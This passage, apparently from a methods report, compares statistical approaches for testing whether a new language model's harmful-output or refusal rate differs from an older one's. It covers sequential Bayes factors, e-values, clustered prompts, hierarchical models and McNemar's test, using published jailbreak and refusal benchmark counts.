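Most Bayes factors spread their prior over many possible differences, so the averages above don't apply to them directly. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) lists applications of sequential Bayes factors in biomedical research, the social sciences and website testing. *Sequential hypothesis testing with Bayes factors* (Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of their efficiency, based on simulated experiments in which a researcher recalculates the Bayes factor as data arrive and stops at a level of evidence chosen in advance. The sequential design typically needed 50% to 70% fewer observations than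 an optimal significance test, with the same or a lower long-run rate of wrong conclusions.

Two features of the simulations limit how far their results apply to model evaluations. The simulations compared the means of two groups rather than two failure rates, and rare failures behave differently. The method was also compared with a significance test that had a fixed sample size. In the example above, Wald's test needed 41% to 49% fewer observations than such a test without using a prior, so much of the reported saving probably comes from stopping early.

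Simulations that run both sequential methods on the same t-test problems are more informative. In one-sided tests where the true effect is exactly the predicted one, Wald's test needs the fewest observations, and a Bayes factor with a wide default prior generally needs the most. Part of this gap arises because the same thresholds give the two methods different error rates. Adjusting the thresholds to equalise the error rates reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. As the prior narrows around the predicted effect, the Bayes factor's average sample size approaches that of Wald's test.

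The ranking can change when the prediction is wrong. If the true effect is smaller than predicted, Wald's test misses it more often than the Bayes factor does. If the effect is much larger, a Bayes factor with a wide prior can stop sooner than Wald's test, because that prior gave large effects some weight. In two-sided tests, a Bayes factor with a very narrow prior around the correct effect beats Wald's test, but only because Wald's test allows for an effect in either direction while the narrow prior in practice allows for only one.

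When failures are rare, wide priors can make a test stop too early. Suppose an evaluator uses the independent-beta test with uniform priors, sends prompts to both models in step, and stops when the Bayes factor reaches 10 in either direction. If neither model fails, BF01 passes 10 after only 19 prompts each, and the evaluator would stop and report strong evidence for equal rates. But if the true rates were 2% and 5%, there would be a 26% chance that neither model failed in its first 19 prompts. A minimum number of prompts would prevent these early stops, and a prior concentrated on low rates would address their cause.

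### Do stopping rules matter?

The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule is that the rule cancels out of the Bayes factor. The probability of a sequence of results is the product of the probabilities of the individual results, multiplied by 1 if the rule ends the test there and 0 if it doesn't. This multiplier depends only on the observed data, so it is the same under both hypotheses.

P-values, by contrast, depend on when the evaluator planned to stop. Suppose the old model is known to fail on 10% of harmful prompts, and the new model fails on 5 of 100, with the fifth failure on the last prompt. To test whether the new model is better, the evaluator computes a one-sided p-value. If the plan was to send exactly 100 prompts, this is the probability that a model with a 10% failure rate would fail five or fewer times, which is 0.058. If the plan was to stop at the fifth failure, it is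 the probability that such a model would need at least 100 prompts to fail five times, which is 0.025. The same responses are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan. The Bayes factor is the same under both plans, and a Bayesian sees no reason why the evaluator's intentions should affect the evidence about the model.

R-bloggers' *Optional stopping with Bayes factors* (2021) traces claims that Bayesian methods stay valid under optional stopping to the 1950s and 1960s, and examines what they mean mathematically. The cancellation argument shows only that the *value* of the Bayes factor doesn't depend on the stopping rule. A stronger claim is that the Bayes factor stays calibrated. If H0 and H1 are each true half the time, and the rates under H1 are drawn from the prior, then H1 is true in ten out of eleven runs that stop at a Bayes factor of 10, whatever the stopping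 rule. This guarantee depends on the prior, so the odds will be wrong if real updates change harmful-output rates much less than the prior predicts.

Neither claim covers how often an evaluator will declare a difference when the rates are equal. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo says she thinks the Bayesian argument neglects this error. She holds that data support a claim only if the method would probably have exposed the claim's flaws. A researcher who keeps sampling until a result looks significant has used a method that was bound to find an effect. The Bayesian measure of evidence stays the same while the probability of reaching it by mistake grows. Mayo argues that reformers who ask scientists to preregister their plans to control such errors can't consistently recommend a measure that ignores those plans.

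Mayo also discusses an example by the statistician Peter Armitage, in which a flat prior on a normal mean makes the Bayesian result match the p-value. Continued sampling then guarantees a posterior distribution with the true value, zero, far out in its tail. Jerome Cornfield replied in 1966 that someone who worries about wrongly rejecting the null must think it might be true, and should therefore give it a positive prior probability, as Jeffreys did. Mayo answers that this prior favors the null too strongly and can make the test very likely to miss small real differences. The uniform-prior test that stopped after 19 prompts shows how serious this problem can be for rare failures.

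The statistician Richard Royall gives another reply. He argues that error probabilities help a researcher design a study, but once the data are in, the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence. He could also point out that misleading evidence is limited, because if H0 is true, the chance of data that favour H1 by more than a factor of c is less than 1/c. Mayo objects that this bound covers only two specific hypotheses chosen in advance, and that practical tests rarely compare two such hypotheses.

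Mayo's claim that a researcher who ignores the sampling plan can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null is too broad. It is correct if the alternative is whichever value fits the data best, because the Bayes factor is then exp(z²/2), which grows whenever z moves further from zero by chance. It is false if the null is a single specific rate and the evaluator fixes a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, before seeing any data. The 1/c bound then holds even when the prior covers many possible rates. Mayo's objection is stronger when the shared rate under the null is unknown, as in most comparisons of two models.

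The choice between the two views also depends on who will use the result. An evaluator updating their own beliefs has good reason to ignore the stopping rule, but a regulator reviewing claims from many developers, each free to decide when to stop testing, needs to know how often such claims will be wrong.

### When a Bayes factor limits false positives

The bound on false positives comes from treating the Bayes factor as a gambler's capital. Return to the new model whose rate is either 2% or 5%, and suppose that 2% is correct. The next prompt multiplies the Bayes factor by 2.5 with probability 0.02 and by 0.95/0.98 with probability 0.98. The expected multiplier is

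0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

So the bet is fair under the null hypothesis. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because any higher chance would make the expected winnings positive. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. An evaluator can therefore check after every prompt, stop when BF10 reaches 20, and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%, or at most 10% if the threshold is 10.

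If the prior covers many possible rates for the new model, the Bayes factor is an average of fair bets, so it is also a fair bet. This argument fails when the old model's rate is unknown too. The Bayes factor then divides by the likelihood averaged over a prior on the models' shared rate, so the bet is fair on average over that prior, but not necessarily at the models' actual rate.

One prompt to each model is enough to show this. With uniform priors, BF10 is 1.5 if exactly one of the models fails and 0.75 otherwise. If both have a failure rate of θ, its expected value is

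0.75 + 1.5·θ(1 − θ)

This averages to 1 over the uniform prior, but it is 1.125 at a shared rate of 50% and 0.78 at 2%. The gap widens with more data, and after 100 prompts per model the expected BF10 is 1.9 at 50% and 0.10 at 2%. So uniform priors make a false positive at any single look much less likely than the bound allows when failures are rare, but the guarantee fails for jailbreak or refusal rates near 50%.

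### E-values for two unknown rates

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under every version of the null hypothesis. An e-process extends this to data that arrive over time. Its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops, so Ville's bound applies. A Bayes factor against one specific rate is an e-process if its prior is proper and fixed in advance, but the ordinary Bayes factor against the hypothesis that two unknown rates are equal is not.

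Rosanne Turner, Alexander Ly and Peter Grünwald found a simple way to construct an e-value for two samples. In each round, the evaluator sends one prompt to each model and, before seeing the responses, predicts a failure rate of a for the old model and b for the new one. The e-value for the round is the probability of the two responses under a and b, divided by their probability if both models had the average rate m = (a + b)/2.

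The average works because of an elementary inequality. Suppose both models really have rate θ, and write x = θ/m and y = (1 − θ)/(1 − m). The expected e-value is

[a·x + (1 − a)·y] × [b·x + (1 − b)·y]

The product of two non-negative numbers is never greater than the square of their average. Here the average is m·x + (1 − m)·y = θ + (1 − θ) = 1, so the expected e-value is at most 1 for every θ. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the shared rate or put a prior on it.

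Multiplying the e-values of successive pairs gives an e-process. The predictions can change from pair to pair as long as they use only earlier responses. Turner, Ly and Grünwald update them from beta priors, so the method can keep much of a Bayesian analysis, but it replaces the denominator of the Bayes factor.

With predicted rates of 2% and 5%, a pair in which only the new model fails multiplies the evidence by 1.45, and a pair in which only the old model fails multiplies it by 0.56. A pair without failures multiplies it by 0.9998, leaving it almost unchanged. With the uniform-prior Bayes factor, by contrast, a run of harmless responses increasingly supports equality.

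The method also extends the earlier example to two unknown rates. Using Wald's thresholds of 16 and 0.21 on the product, and again ignoring overshoot, the evaluator would send each model about 277 prompts on average if the true rates were 2% and 5%, and about 312 if both were 2%. The fixed one-sided test needs 463 per model. These averages assume the predictions are exactly right. An evaluator who has to learn the rates during the test will need more prompts, but the false-positive guarantee still holds.

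### E-values in language-model evaluations

Several 2026 papers apply e-values to language models. They report large reductions in sample size, but few of them measure how many samples a significance test with a fixed sample size would have needed.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) search for groups of inputs on which a system performs below a chosen standard. The null hypothesis is that no such group makes up at least 5% of inputs. Their simplest e-process is Wald's likelihood ratio, which compares the minimum acceptable score with a slightly lower one, much as in the known-rate example. More flexible versions adapt to the failure rate as results arrive, or allow for a period when the auditor is still looking for the weakness.

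They first tested the methods on science questions, running each one 100 times on a simulated model that was weaker in chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak area needed 15 to 25 observations to detect the weakness. They then audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 judgements, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where accuracy was low, without seeing the category labels.

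Much of this efficiency comes from choosing which case to examine next, not from the e-value itself. Auditors that used the same kind of e-process but followed a sampling plan fixed in advance found weaknesses less often and frequently passed the faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against treating a pass from a weak auditor as proof that a system is robust.

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates one model's average score instead of comparing two. It combines a smaller model's predictions with a sampling rule that picks uncertain examples more often, and stops when its confidence interval is 5 percentage points wide. The experiments covered six pairs of models on three public test sets, with 50 runs each.

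| Test set | Standard e-process | E-process without the smaller model's predictions | *CELEUS* | Saving over the standard e-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

The middle column samples at random, so more than half of each reduction comes from changing how the interval is built. All three methods are sequential, meaning they permit continuous checking. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width, calculated once at a planned sample size, needs at most about 1,540 examples. The comparison isn't exact, because *CELEUS* also accounts for the difference between the test set and the wider population it came from. Still, its saving of 54% to 62% is relative to another sequential method, and continuous checking requires extra examples.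 Failing to account for continuous checking can make an interval miss the true value too often. In a simulated test, an earlier method that also stopped at a target width missed it 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, are more cautious about selective sampling. They used older models' results to predict which of 500 synthetic questions a new model would answer correctly, and compared several rules for choosing the next question. No rule was always best, and random selection was often competitive. Poor predictions slowed the likelihood-ratio version of their method more than the version based on simple bets.

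*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to comparing an old model with a new one. It covers programs that improve themselves by proposing edited versions and keeping at most one per round. In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives, in six series of eight rounds. Each round compared eight candidates with the current version on 1,500 mathematics questions and 1,500 general-knowledge questions. To be kept, a candidate had to gain at least 2 points in mathematics and lose no more than 2 in general knowledge.

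The method reads the questions in random order and stops once it has either identified a qualifying candidate or ruled them all out. The scores are already fixed and each question comes up only once, so the remaining uncertainty shrinks as the method reads more scores. The table shows how many of each round's 27,000 scores the method read before stopping.

| Method | Share of scores read |
|---|---|
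| Certain bounds only (every unread score could be 0 or 1) | 39.9% |
| Sequential test | 23.2% |
| Sequential test with predictions from earlier rounds | 19.4% |

Neither sequential version gave a wrong verdict in 384 runs. Without a sequential test, a random subset about as large as the smallest share gave the correct verdict only 78.9% of the time. The sequential test does better because it drops hopeless candidates quickly and uses more of its budget on close ones. A common shortcut, accepting the first candidate that beats the current version on three questions, wrongly accepted a candidate in 57.8% of runs.

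The guarantee requires reading the questions in random order. In a separate test on published scores for 95 models, a fixed order reduced the share of questions read from 38.2% to 27.7%, but 20.8% of the verdicts were wrong. Reading fewer scores doesn't save a proportional amount of time, because evaluators run prompts in batches. In a live rerun of one round, the methods generated 48% to 62% of the text that a complete evaluation would have required. With small initial batches, the sequential test took about as long as the complete evaluation.

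Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, check the results only after each full run of a test set. They compared ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and established which model was better in 41 of the 45 pairs after two full runs, 67% fewer than the best competing method needed. Their simulations also show that methods which treat questions as independent draws from one population can give false positives when one model is better on some questions and worse on others, or when several scores come from the same conversation. Using e-values to allow for repeated looks does not correct a wrong model of how the responses depend on one another.

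## Experiments on language-model evaluations: what Bayesian analysis gains with few prompts

No published study appears to have applied both Bayes factors and significance tests to the harmful-output counts of two versions of a language model. The closest work estimates differences with mixed-effects models, which give each prompt its own baseline failure rate. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases this way. Attacks succeeded 8 percentage points more often on the newer GPT models than on the older ones and 10 points more often on the newer Claude models, but less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) fitted a Bayesian mixed-effects model to attack results on 363 prompts, using ratings of the responses by 18 people.

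Most other experiments with Bayesian methods in this field concern estimation, such as how wide an error bar should be. They bear on the Bayes factor only indirectly, because an interval and a Bayes factor can support different conclusions from the same data. For example, if one model fails on 0 of 100 prompts and the other on 5 of 100, uniform priors give a 95% interval of 0.5 to 10.4 percentage points for the increase in the failure rate. That interval excludes zero, even though the Bayes factor slightly favours equal rates.

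### Error bars for one model

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often different 95% intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true accuracy rates and, for each one, simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The usual interval, based on the normal approximation, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 questions it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller test sets. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size.

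The Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, contains every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from θ rather than from the observed rate. Like the Bayesian interval, it therefore keeps a sensible width when a model never fails. For 0 failures in 100 prompts, its upper limit is 3.7%, compared with 3.6% for the Bayesian interval and 0% for the normal approximation.

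The table gives the exact probability that each of the three methods produces a 95% interval containing the true rate, given 100 prompts. It covers the low rates that matter in safety testing.

| True failure rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 92% |
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 97% |

The normal approximation does badly mainly because counts of zero failures are common. At a true rate of 2%, a model has a 13% chance of passing all 100 prompts, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true rate for the same failure counts in all three rows, so Wilson intervals give the same improvement in coverage without a prior. Some evaluations already report them, including *RefusalBench*, a public ranking of models by how often they refuse biology prompts.

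The main simulation also favoured the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform prior that the analysis assumed. When the two match, a Bayesian 95% interval contains the true rate 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. They therefore repeated the experiment with rates drawn from narrower distributions centred on 17%, 50% and 83%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but less so as the sample size grew, and their coverage was generally at least as good as the normal approximation's. The highest fixed rate was an accuracy of 95%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 5%, so these tests do not cover the rarest failures.

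### Error bars for the difference between two models

When Bowyer and colleagues compared two models on separate sets of questions, the normal approximation again gave intervals that were too narrow, while the Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage. For the odds ratio, the frequentist alternative was an interval derived from Fisher's test, which always reaches its stated coverage but is too wide, as expected from Altham's link between the test and a pessimistic prior. With 10 questions per model, 17% of these intervals were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions 1.9% were.

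The comparison left out a stronger frequentist method for the difference in rates. Bowyer and colleagues mention an interval that Robert Newcombe described in 1998, which combines the two models' Wilson intervals, but they consider it harder to implement. For 0/100 against 5/100 it gives much the same answer as the Bayesian method:

| Method | 95% interval for the increase, in percentage points |
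|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.7 to 9.3 |
| Newcombe | 0.3 to 11.2 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.5 to 10.4 |

A further simulation gave both models the same questions and made their results correlated, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The Bayesian intervals had better coverage than the normal approximation and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. But when Bowyer and colleagues fixed the two models' rates to be equal, the Bayesian interval and the normal approximation for paired data had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval did better when the rates differed.

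If an evaluator declares a difference whenever the interval excludes zero, the false-positive rate is the share of intervals that exclude zero when the two models' rates are equal. The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect fewer false positives from the Bayesian method. The simulation also omits McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes/no results.

### Why repeated responses are not independent samples

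Evaluators can easily enlarge a small test by collecting several responses to each prompt, but the extra responses usually add less information than new prompts would. Suppose an evaluator has 20 harmful prompts and collects five responses to each from both models. The old model never fails. The new model fails all five times on two prompts and never on the other 18.

| What the evaluator counts | Old model against new | Fisher's two-sided p | Bayes factor, uniform priors |
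|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0/100 against 10/100 | 0.0015 | BF10 = 26 |
| Prompts with any failure | 0/20 against 2/20 | 0.49 | BF01 = 2.6 |

Counting responses gives strong evidence of a difference, but counting prompts gives weak evidence against one. The formulas for the significance test and the Bayes factor both wrongly assume that all 100 responses are independent, so switching from one method to the other doesn't help.

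The usual correction replaces the number of responses with an effective number:

effective responses = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

where n is the total number of responses, m is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. (This is separate from the effective sample size in the z approximation, which adjusts only for there being two groups.) In the example, the new model always gives the same result on the same prompt, so ρ is 1 and the 100 responses are worth 100/5 = 20. The table shows what 100 responses are worth under other designs.

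| Design | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 prompts, 2 responses each | 91 | 67 | 53 |
| 20 prompts, 5 responses each | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 10 prompts, 10 responses each | 53 | 18 | 11 |

With 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number can never exceed 40, no matter how many responses the evaluator collects.

A clustered standard error estimates the effect of this correlation from the data. If y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the observed failure rate, the variance of the estimated rate becomes

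ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n + (1/n²) · Σ (yi − ȳ)(yj − ȳ)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses to the same prompt. For the new model, this raises the standard error from 3.0 percentage points to 6.7, exactly as if there had been 20 responses. If the ten failures had instead come from ten different prompts, the standard error would have been only 2.2 points, because the data would show no sign that failures cluster.

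Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, intervals based on them contained the true rate too rarely in small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate had the right coverage at every size. But the simulated data came from that same model, and the correlation within groups averaged about 0.6, so failing to model it properly did more harm than usual. The simulations also didn't test a frequentist version of this model, which can be fitted by maximum likelihood.

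Whether the correction is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If only these 20 prompts matter, the repeated responses are highly informative, and the new model is clearly worse on two of them. If the prompts stand for a wider class of attacks, the evaluator has sampled that class only 20 times. A developer who reports a rate on "the stated test set" is describing only those prompts, but readers may assume the rate applies to the wider class.

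### When different prompts are near-duplicates

Test sets can have the same problem even with one response per prompt, because attackers and researchers often write many variations on a successful attack. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) represent each prompt as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and group prompts whose numbers are similar. Each group has one success rate with a uniform prior. Their statistical model treats the number of groups as unknown, averages over the plausible groupings and gives every group equal weight in the overall rate.

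The experiments tested the method on four sets of attacks from the security scanner Garak, with 25 responses per prompt from two small, older language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. When the method predicted results on prompts it hadn't seen, its average error was 4% to 73% lower than that of statistical models without the grouping.

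The grouping also changed the comparison between the two language models. One set of attacks tries to make a model output control codes that can disrupt other software. The table gives the estimated success rate of these attacks.

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average over prompts | 31% | 21% |
| Automatic grouping by meaning | 26% | 24% |
| Grouping by human annotators | 20% | 23% |

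A gap of 10 percentage points almost disappears with automatic grouping and reverses with human grouping. Much of this change comes from weighting, because a simple average counts an attack with 20 variants 20 times as much as an attack with one, while the grouped analyses count them equally. An evaluator has to decide which average is relevant before using any test, Bayesian or not, to determine whether two models differ.

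The study's intervals need more caution than its averages. For the same attacks on Mamba-2.8B, one of the ungrouped Bayesian models has a reported interval of 31% to 31%, although with roughly 1,450 responses, sampling error alone would make the interval extend about 2.4 points in either direction.

### What partial pooling does

A hierarchical model treats the failure rates of related groups as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the groups' data. Each group's estimate then combines its own data with information from the other groups. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it falls between analysing every group separately and merging them all.

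Suppose that failure rates across categories of harm follow a Beta(1,19) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and the weight of 20 prompts. A category with 2 failures in 10 prompts then has an estimated rate of (1 + 2)/(20 + 10) = 10% instead of 20%, and one with no failures in 10 has an estimated rate of 1/30, or 3.3%, instead of zero. Extreme results from small categories are often luck, so these estimates tend to be more accurate on average. However, a model update may really have raised the failure rate in one category, and in safety testing it is a drawback that these estimates will understate the increase until there is enough data to show it.

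In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software for such models and recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their method can separate variation between models, subject areas, tasks and repeated attempts. *Same Model, Different Weakness* used a similar structure to separate the effects of particular prompts and raters from differences between models.

Their direct comparison of two models, however, shows no saving in sample size. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning test sets of 257 to 3,498 questions each. In ordinary t-tests, GPT-4o was better on one coding set and one reasoning set. The hierarchical model gave similar differences, as expected with so many questions.

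The example closest to the small-sample case used GAIA, a test of AI agents that browse the web and use tools. The researchers ran each AI model ten times per task at each setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, so repeated attempts at a task were highly correlated. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability fitted these results better than one that didn't. But the dataset contained 11,650 attempts, and nobody knew the true success rates, so we can't tell from this example how often the method reaches the right conclusion from little data.

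On its *HiBayES* web page, the UK AI Security Institute, which employs the researchers, presents smaller datasets and lower costs as practical benefits of the framework. Partial pooling could well provide these benefits for estimates of individual categories. It has less scope to do so in an overall comparison of two models, because it shares evidence between categories without adding any new failures to count.

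### Deciding by whether intervals overlap

Luettgau and colleagues declare a difference between two models when their 95% intervals don't overlap, rather than using Bayes factors. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the same rule for repeated attempts at mathematics problems. It also reports that its Bayesian estimates produce stable rankings from far fewer samples than Pass@k, a common score based on whether any of k attempts succeeds. The reported saving is relative to Pass@k rather than to a significance test.

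The overlap rule is much stricter than an ordinary 5% test. If two estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. That is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, or a p-value of 0.006. The rule needs about 66% more prompts than the 5% test to reach 80% power. With uniform priors and an old model that never fails in 100 prompts, the new model must fail eight times before the intervals separate, the same number needed for a BF10 above 3.

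Luettgau and colleagues also propose a less safe rule for equivalence, under which two models are judged to perform equally well if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose the old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new model fails on none of 20. With uniform priors, the old model's interval runs from roughly 1% to 3% and the new model's from 0% to 13%. The models would count as equivalent, although the new model's failure rate could be six times as high. Having less data on the new model makes the rule easier to satisfy, a defect that an equivalence test with a fixed margin doesn't have.

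### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Evaluators can also need fewer responses if they repeat only the prompts whose results are still uncertain. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own pass rate and estimate how many prompts exceed a chosen threshold. For JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests on which a pass is a refusal, they used a Beta(1/2,1/2) prior because they expected a model to refuse a given request either nearly always or almost never.

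After each response, the method updates the probability γ that the prompt's pass rate exceeds the threshold. The uncertainty about that prompt is γ(1 − γ), which is largest when γ is one half. The method then calculates how much one more response to each prompt would reduce this uncertainty on average, and chooses the prompt with the largest reduction. The baseline cycles through all the prompts in order.

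Adaptive choice needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than this baseline on two tests of AI agents. The table shows how the reduction varied with the threshold. ALFWorld tests agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| Pass-rate threshold | GAIA | ALFWorld | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 27% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 47% | Baseline's final accuracy not reached |
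| 0.95 | 67% | 40% | 0% |

The baseline used the same priors and Bayesian updating, so the saving comes from the choice of prompts and not from replacing a significance test. The saving also depends on the measure of accuracy. Kher and colleagues mostly measured how quickly each method approached the Bayesian estimate from all the stored responses. By this measure, after an average of ten responses per prompt, the baseline's error on the agent tests was at least three times that of the adaptive method. When they instead measured error against the simple count of prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the baseline's error was only 2% to 11% larger.

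GPT-4o mini, the model in the JailbreakBench experiment, refused most of the harmful requests almost every time, which explains why the adaptive method showed no gain at a threshold of 0.95. With the Beta(1/2,1/2) prior, nine refusals in a row are enough to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 80%, but 38 are needed to be equally sure that the rate is above 95%. About 95 of the 100 prompts had observed refusal rates above 95%, so confirming all of them would take about 3,600 of the 5,000 responses in the full budget. An adaptive method can hardly improve on equal shares when nearly every prompt needs the same large number of responses. At a threshold of 0.8, the same prompts would need only about 860 responses, leaving most of the budget for the few uncertain ones. Safety evaluators will often face the less favourable case, in which the model refuses nearly everything and the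 standard for reliability is strict.

High thresholds also make the result depend heavily on the prior. After five refusals in a row, the probability that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 95% is 26% with a uniform prior, 54% with Beta(1/2,1/2) and 89% with Beta(0.1,0.1). On JailbreakBench, with an average of five responses per prompt, changing the prior changed the error in the estimated number of reliable prompts by 60 to 70 prompts out of 100.

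Repeating prompts still helps to find rare but severe weaknesses. Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the 100 harmful requests less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request could get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. A test with one response per prompt would record a single failure for that request and couldn't show whether the model usually refuses it.

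An evaluator who chooses prompts adaptively can't estimate the average failure rate across prompts by dividing total failures by total responses. Suppose one prompt in 100 fails half the time, the others never fail, and the method collects half of all responses from the risky prompt. A quarter of the responses will then be failures, although the average rate across prompts is 0.5%. The evaluator has to estimate each prompt's failure rate and average the estimates. The usual two-model test relies on total counts, so it doesn't suit data collected this way.

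To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues add the expected reductions in uncertainty for both and send each chosen prompt to both. They simulated 50 prompts, of which 34 were hard for both systems, six were easy for both, and ten had a pass rate of 60% for one system and 99% for the other.

| Responses per system | Cycling through prompts | Choosing prompts jointly | Choosing separately for each system |
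|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.5% correct | 84.1% correct | 91.8% correct |
| 50 | 93.9% correct | 99.4% correct | 99.8% correct |

Choosing prompts separately for each system identified the better system most often, but it usually tested the two systems on different mixes of prompts. Kher and colleagues prefer the joint rule because, with separate choices, part of any estimated difference could come from how the method allocated the responses. One system was always better in this simulation, and each run had to end with one system chosen as better, so the results can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate. On the prompts where the systems differed, the gap was 39 percentage points, far larger than a typical change in harmful output between two versions of a model.

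## Data from released models: shared prompts, judge error and very low rates

Evaluators of released models usually send both versions the same prompts and have another model judge the responses, so the two counts of harmful responses are rarely both independent and error-free. Sharing prompts can cut the number of prompts needed by about 40%, while a judge that makes occasional mistakes can nearly double it.

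### McNemar's test and its Bayes factor

When both models answer the same set of prompts, the prompts on which both fail or neither fails add equally to the two failure counts, so they don't help to show which rate is higher. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which only the new model or only the old one fails.

Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new model fails and c the number on which only the old model fails. If the two rates are equal, each discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. For larger counts, the test uses

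z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The Bayes factor needs a prior for the probability that a discordant pair is a failure by the new model. Under H0 this probability is one half. Under H1 it has a uniform prior, which makes every value of b from 0 to b + c equally probable. Dividing the two probabilities of the observed split gives

BF01 = (b + c + 1) · C(b + c, b) / 2^(b + c)

If the result of 0/100 against 5/100 comes from shared prompts, b is 5 and c is 0. The p-value is then 2/32, or 0.063, and BF01 is 6/32, so BF10 is 5.3. With separate uniform priors on the two rates, BF10 was 0.66.

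| Prompts on which only the new model fails (c = 0) | Exact McNemar p | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 16 |

The Bayes factor now passes 3 at four failures instead of eight, and it does so before the p-value falls below 0.05. With so few discordant pairs, a Bayes factor of 3 is a looser criterion than 5% significance.

Most of this change comes from the prior, and little comes from pairing. If failures are rare, the evaluator can apply nearly the same formula to failure counts from two separate, equally sized groups of prompts. A prior on how failures split between the models doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so it avoids the penalty imposed by uniform priors on the rates.

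Under the same prior, a result with no failures is uninformative. If neither model fails on any of 1,000 shared prompts, there are no discordant pairs and BF01 is exactly 1, compared with 501 under separate uniform priors. Reaching a BF01 of 10 takes about 156 evenly split discordant pairs, or about 3,900 prompts if the models disagree on 4% of them.

### Refusals with and without tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides paired counts from a safety experiment. The researchers sent harmful requests with images to 11 models, once without tools and once with tools such as zooming and text recognition. They compared two settings of each model rather than two versions, but the same statistics apply. On three test sets, every model refused less often with tools, and all 33 McNemar tests were significant at the 5% level.

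The paired Bayes factor (BF10) calculated from the published counts is above 10 in 31 of the 33 comparisons. The table shows the two exceptions and, for contrast, two results for GPT-5.4.

| Model and test set | Failed to refuse only with tools | Failed to refuse only without tools | McNemar p | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, VLSBench | 236 | 192 | 0.038 | BF01 = 1.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, VLSBench | 256 | 193 | 0.003 | BF10 = 4.9 |
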